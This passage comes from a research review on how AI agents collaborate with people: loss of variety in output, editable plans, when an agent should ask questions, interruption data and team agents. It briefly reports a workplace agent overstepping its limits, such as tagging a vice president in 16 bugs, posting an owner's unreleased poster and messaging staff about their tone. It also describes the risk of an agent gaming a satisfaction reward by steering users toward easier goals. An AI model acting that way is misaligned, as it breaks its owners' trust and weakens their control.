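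Switching between AI products may not solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which different models gave similar answers, and another study in which people's work stayed more alike even after they stopped using AI. In their own study, they found that variety held up better when the agent drew on a mixture of models and personas and let people develop ideas with it in smaller steps. Developers can therefore reduce the loss of variety, but asking one model to "be more original" probably isn't enough.

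The AI help in two of the largest experiments here came from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Better models will probably raise the quality of each piece further, which would give people more reason to accept the first answer. Variety could therefore fall even if the models' own output becomes somewhat more diverse.

### Fixation on an early draft

Psychologists use the term fixation for getting stuck on one idea or method and failing to consider others. Experts are prone to a version of it. In studies that Hou and colleagues describe, most expert chess players missed a three-move win when the position also had a more familiar five-move win.

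An early AI draft may cause fixation in a similar way, and several findings fit this explanation. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the stories of writers who were offered an AI idea were about 5% more similar to such ideas than the stories of people who worked alone. Chen and Chan attribute the ghostwriter's poor results to anchoring, in which later versions stay close to the first one a person sees. *Partnering with Generative AI* examined 20 conversations from people whose ideas the AI had rewritten, and 90% of these people had accepted the new version without developing it. ArchUp's *Who Leads the Design?* describes two poetry experiments by McGuire and colleagues. Professional poets rated complete AI poems that people had edited as less creative than poems people wrote alone.

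These studies measured what people produced after seeing AI text, but they didn't establish that the draft's polish was the cause. People may accept a finished poem because it looks complete, because they think it's better than anything they could write, or because a paid online task gives them little reason to continue. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to show the same idea to some people as rough notes and to others as finished prose. Until someone runs that experiment, the advice that agents should show rough sketches first is a reasonable guess.

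AI can also reduce fixation. The professional designers tried an average of 3.7 ideas while brainstorming with the image generator, compared with 1.9 without it. Designers can more easily discard an image that took seconds to generate than a sketch that took half an hour.

Hou and colleagues also attribute the experts' slow execution to fixation, but their evidence is indirect. Professionals who used AI only for execution made about 16 revisions, compared with 13 for those without AI, and said that the work departed from their usual routine. They may have revised more because they were clinging to old methods, or because the tool's images were hard to adjust.

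### Whose ideas and taste

AI can still be original, as OpenAI's mathematics results show. Similar output does less harm in mathematics than in writing or design, because a correct proof settles a question even if every copy of the model would have found the same one. A novel or a poster loses some of its value when many like it already exist.

Supporters of delegation can point out that many clients need only one good poster, and that a client can have an agent produce 50 versions and pick a favourite, which keeps the person's taste in the process even if the ideas are the agent's. This works well for a single client but less well for a publisher, a research field or a whole market, where people depend on others to try something different. It also depends on the 50 versions differing in ways that matter, which Qwen3's sheets of dark matter did not.

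A loss of variety can harm practical decisions too. Yao describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which advice from an AI made people's answers more accurate but more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked, and groups working with AI became far less effective than groups without it. A team that relies on its members to catch each other's mistakes may therefore have reason to collect everyone's ideas before anyone consults the AI.

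## What a collaborative agent would need

Developers could build some of these precautions into the agent so that people don't have to remember them. A collaborative agent would need a plan that its user can change and a way to judge when to ask a question. It would also have to learn from what people do with its output and fit in with the way a team already works. Researchers have built prototypes that do parts of this, but each one takes some of the time or attention that delegation is meant to save.

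### A plan that both sides can change

Many agents show their plan in a chat window, where the user can comment on it but can't edit it. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) put the plan inside the document where a researcher keeps project notes. They had first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One explained that "the process is as helpful as the final result".

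Cocoa works like this:

1. The researcher highlights a question in the document. The agent proposes several plans, and the researcher picks one.
2. The researcher edits, adds or deletes steps, as in any bulleted list, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves.
3. If an edit makes the later steps useless, the agent replaces them. Suppose step 2 was to choose some key papers and step 3 was to search for similar ones. If the researcher changes step 2 to list leading authors, step 3 has no papers to start from, so the agent writes a new step that can use the authors.
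4. The agent runs the plan straight through or one step at a time, and stops when it reaches a step that belongs to the researcher.
5. The researcher can correct a result, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. They can also go back and change the plan.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant on questions from their own projects. Both ran on GPT-4o and had the same search tools. The median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat assistant, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results didn't differ significantly. Participants spent about a third of the session reading output with Cocoa and just over half with the chat assistant. They therefore had more control with Cocoa and used it, but there is no clear sign that this led to better research.

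The most useful evidence from Cocoa is that users' goals can develop during a task. In most of the experiments on incomplete requests, a fixed answer key defined what the user wanted. Cocoa's users had real projects, and some worked out what they wanted to explore only after seeing the results of the first few steps. This happened again when seven of them chose to continue using it for a week. The group was small and self-selected, so their interviews can't show how common such changes are, but they do show that the changes happen in real projects.

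In the 90-minute lab sessions, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. In the week-long trial, they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and developing the main argument. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do.

A shared plan can also increase the agent's influence. Participants in the lab edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15, so they left most steps as the agent had written them. The plans may have been good, but in Anthropic's trial of judgment calls, analysts usually followed an agent that stated its preference first, and an agent that drafts the plan always does this. Cocoa lets users choose from several plans, which might weaken this effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

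### What editing a plan costs

Larger plans need better tools. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a tool that draws a plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for a specialised agent, such as one that searches the web or does calculations, and the arrows show which results each subtask needs.

The user can edit boxes and arrows by hand, or have the system merge several boxes or split one. They can also write feedback in ordinary language, about the whole plan $P$ or only a selected part $S$. If $\Delta$ is the feedback, the new plan $P'$ is

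$$P' = \text{planner}(P, \Delta) \quad \text{or} \quad P' = \text{planner}(S, \Delta) \oplus (P \setminus S)$$

In the second case, the planner rewrites only the selected part. AMBIPOM then fits the new version back into the rest of the plan (written $\oplus$), which works only if the new version still takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs.

Thirteen people at an industrial research lab used AMBIPOM to repair flawed plans for eight questions, such as the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. For four of the questions, they could only edit the plan by hand and comment on it as a whole. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part and merge or split boxes. Editing felt less demanding with the extra tools (3.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but participants got fewer answers right, 33 of 52 (63%) against 37 of 52 (71%). That difference is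 too small to show that the extra tools did harm, and it doesn't show that they helped. Each question took a little over eight minutes with either set of tools.

Participants checked the agents' work carefully at first, but accepted plausible results as they got tired. Sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, and someone supervising agents for a whole working day might check even less. He and colleagues conclude that the hard part is verifying edits and fitting them together, not making them. They suggest that the software preview each change and warn about broken connections.

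Users may also misjudge which edits are safe. Some participants thought that commenting on the whole plan was like "rolling a dice", since the planner might change anything. But in a separate test on 1,150 damaged plans, commenting on the whole plan left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average, whatever kind of repair the plan needed. On arithmetic problems, plans revised as a whole led to the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% when the planner was given only the part selected for revision and 66% when it revised that part but was also given the rest of the plan.

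In this test, the feedback on whole plans named the exact steps to change, which real users might not do. The planner was GPT-4o, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with either method.

### When to act, ask or wait

Even with a good plan, an agent has to decide when to involve the person. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed that the system estimate how likely the person is to want an action, then compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was a program that read a user's email and could offer to schedule a meeting.

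The earlier calculation of when a question is worth asking was for an agent that already had a task. Horvitz's rule also covers agents that might act without being asked. Suppose an agent reads an email that mentions lunch on Friday and could add the lunch to the user's calendar. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants it added. The values in the table are invented.

| What the agent does | Value if the user wants the entry | Value if they don't | Expected value |
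|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it | 10 | −10 | $20p - 10$ |
| Asks first | 8 | −2 | $10p - 2$ |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when $p$ is above 20%, and acting is better than asking when $p$ is above 80%. If the user is busy and the value of asking is 2 lower, asking is best only when $p$ is between 40% and 60%. A more harmful mistake raises the threshold for acting. If an unwanted invitation to a client has a value of −50, the agent should send one without asking only when $p$ is above 96%. An agent that follows this rule might fill in a calendar without asking but nearly always ask before contacting anyone.

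The difficulty is estimating $p$. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict when a person will step in, which is closely related to $p$. Their dataset, CowCorpus, records 20 people doing 400 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. The researchers set half of the tasks, and participants chose the rest.

People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get past obstacles such as captchas, and to state preferences they had left out of their request. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent is about to buy the wrong one.

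Participants also differed in how they stepped in. Some rarely did, some took over late and finished the task themselves, some stepped in often, and some made brief corrections and handed control back. The researchers had set a program to find exactly four groups, and the study had only 20 people, so the groups are a rough description rather than established types.

Before each action, the trained model predicts whether the user would step in, based on what has happened so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. If it predicts that the user would, the agent asks. Training improved the predictions by 61.4% to 63.4% in relative terms. In a further study with live agents, users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. Huq and colleagues excluded people who rarely stepped in from the training and test data, so these predictions may not suit users who prefer to be left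 alone.

This method also learns only from problems that people noticed. In Ma and colleagues' data-science study, most of the professionals who built a model missed a serious flaw in it. An agent trained on those sessions would learn to continue where it should have stopped. Predicting interruptions can spare users some annoyance, but it won't find the judgment calls they overlook.

### How often people and Claude Code stop each other

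Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on initiative from everyday use of Claude Code. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is one continuous stretch of its work. Experienced users interrupted in about 9%. But the share of sessions in which users let Claude act without approving each step rose with experience too, from about 20% to more than 40%.

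Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other new users from the start.

Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for Claude's questions and for people's interruptions, as classified by Claude.

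| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
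| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent should present a judgment call to the user as a choice of approaches. The agent writes the list, so the user has real control only if the list includes the options that matter. The low figure for changed requirements does not necessarily mean that goals rarely shift, because users can also change their minds between turns without interrupting the agent.

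Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The data measure how often Claude asked questions, but not whether the answers improved the work.

The approval figures describe an earlier version of the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would review each action for most individual and team subscribers, letting safe actions through and blocking risky ones. This should remove many interruptions, but it only deals with danger. A program can recognise a command that would delete a folder, but not which of two reasonable designs the user would prefer.

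### Finding out what happened to the output

A human colleague usually learns whether anyone used their draft, but an agent often doesn't, because the person moves the output to another program to work on it. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) captured this work, which the agent doesn't see. They recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations, for a total of 115 hours, as they used Claude and other AI tools on problems from their own jobs.

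Two annotators then labelled what people did with 692 of the AI outputs. People used 65.9% of them as they were, changed 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. One architect, for instance, asked Claude for a room layout and liked how it divided the space, but rebuilt the walls in design software to fix the route through the lobby. Claude would not have been able to tell from the chat that part of its layout had failed.

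An output that professionals use unchanged isn't necessarily good, since they may be too busy to consider alternatives. Legal professionals changed 41% of outputs, about twice the rate in any other field. They may have received worse drafts or read their drafts more carefully.

Hayati and colleagues then tested whether leading models could predict these reactions from the video. In the harder version, the recording stopped after the AI delivered its output but before the person responded, while the easier version included the response. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three reactions. F1 combines how often a model is right when it predicts a reaction with the share of actual cases it finds.

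| Model | Forecasting the response | Recognising it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "used unchanged" | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.3% | 71.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's scores come from at most about half of the cases, to save money, so its lead over Claude may not be real. Either way, the models are clearly weak at forecasting what people will do with an output. In 71% of the cases where people rejected an output, Gemini 3.1 Pro had predicted that they would use it unchanged. An agent this confident would have no reason to ask a question when it most needed to. Giving the models a longer record of the session didn't reliably help.

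Models do better once they can see the response, so agents might learn more from seeing the finished file than from guessing. This would reduce privacy, because someone has to let the agent, or the company behind it, watch what happens outside the chat.

In the recordings, professionals who did more of their own work while the agent was busy tended to be less satisfied with the collaboration. The rank correlation was −0.24, so working in parallel accounts for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction rankings. Hayati and colleagues suggest that coordinating two streams of work takes effort, but people may also turn to other work because the agent is slow or disappointing. Lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that they got less done.

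### Rewarding the whole conversation

When a grader scores each reply separately, a complete answer to a vague request looks more helpful than a question, because the user hasn't yet received any help from the question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for how the rest of the conversation turns out.

Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $m$ the model's reply, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal. The reward is the average score of the whole conversation over the ways in which it might continue:

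$$MR(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[ R(h, m, f \mid g) \right]$$

The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R = S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + L$$

Here $S$ measures how well the final result meets the goal, $n$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $L$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The training program estimates the average by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply and scoring the result. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation.

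In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The user objects, and the corrected version is still wrong. The model trained with the new reward first asks how the function should behave, then writes code that passes every test. A grader that scores only the first reply rates the ordinary model's code higher than the question, but including the next few turns reverses that ranking.

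Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way and compared it with the same model when only told to ask questions. In simulated conversations, both had very low accuracy, but the trained model did modestly better, scoring 16.5% compared with 12.5% on mathematics problems and 13.0% compared with 11.0% on coding.

They also recruited 201 people online to each write a document with one of three versions of the model. People who used the trained version were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and finished 10.4% sooner. The version that was only told to ask questions was the slowest of the three, partly because it asked unnecessary ones. Training therefore seems to improve both the choice and the number of questions. The writers judged their own documents, so the study doesn't show that other readers would have preferred them.

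Training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the training is worthwhile only when the share of ambiguous questions is above

$$\frac{90.4 - 72.3}{(52.8 - 16.3) + (90.4 - 72.3)} \approx 0.33$$

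A third is a lot for someone who uses an assistant mainly to look things up, though perhaps not for someone planning a project.

The simulated user in this training again has a fixed goal, such as reproducing a published article that the model can't see. The fixed goal limits what the model can learn, but it also acts as a safeguard. If developers rewarded real users' satisfaction instead, an agent could score well by steering people towards an easier goal. Dutta and colleagues warned of this danger.

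Work from 2026 is moving towards evidence from real people, although some training still uses a simulated user, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. The models trained on CowCorpus learned from real interventions. Hayati and colleagues propose using people's reactions to AI outputs as a training signal, but haven't yet trained an agent with them. This signal has the same weakness as satisfaction ratings, because people are more likely to use a persuasive output whether or not it is right.

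Agents could also be taught to work out what their partners are thinking. For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 25 pairs of people copy a route that only one of them could see on a map. Afterwards, participants explained each of their actions (2,987 in total), including what they had thought their partner meant. These explanations helped language models predict what people would do next, but the six models tested were still poor at working out the thoughts on their own. Copying a route is also much simpler than most knowledge work.

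### Fitting into a team

An agent that serves a whole team has to deal with several people's expectations at once. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a Google study of an agent that more than 20 teams at the company used over five months. It had its own account and a memory for each team, and it could read the team's chats and shared documents. It could also act without being asked, for example by reporting bugs or scheduling meetings. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

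The agent sometimes helped in ways that a private assistant couldn't. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier but that had got lost in the chat. The lead approved it. One user said the agent had found a bug using an approach that no person would have tried.

It also broke rules that nobody had written down. It treated old drafts as current and covered one team's documents with comments about "errors" that were only differences between versions. Developers lost part of a morning dealing with these comments. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, and it posted a link to a poster that its owner wasn't ready to show anyone.

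The agent also harmed the way people worked with each other. One user described a "bystander effect", in which colleagues assumed someone was handling a request for help because the agent had reacted to it. Others felt watched, especially after the agent sent people private messages about their tone. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats the agent couldn't see.

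The developers kept private conversations with the agent out of its memory for the group. This protected confidences, but the agent then couldn't act on background that someone had given it privately, which a good project manager would do.

Qadri and colleagues recommend starting agents on tightly limited tasks and giving them more autonomy as the team comes to trust them. One team already treated the agent like a new employee and kept it to low-stakes work in an internal chat. But users noticed that the agent could be excellent at debugging and still get social norms wrong. Success at one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of success at another, so an agent would probably have to earn permission for each kind of action separately.

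The researchers didn't test gradual autonomy against the alternative. They deliberately interviewed both enthusiasts and critics, so the interviews can't show how common each problem was or whether the teams got more done. Some co-authors had built the agent, though a separate group conducted and analysed the interviews.

Early trust may be a poor guide to an agent's value. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate in short weekly sessions over five weeks. They randomly assigned each team either a version that challenged the group when it agreed too quickly or one that invited quieter members to speak. Students rated the inviting version less helpful throughout, but the teams that used it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end.

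The study had only 48 students and measured how well they felt they had worked together, not the quality of their work. It also had no teams without an agent, so both versions of the agent might have been worse than having none. But if the pattern holds in workplaces, a manager who uses helpfulness ratings from the first few weeks to decide how much freedom to give an agent could end up restricting the wrong one.
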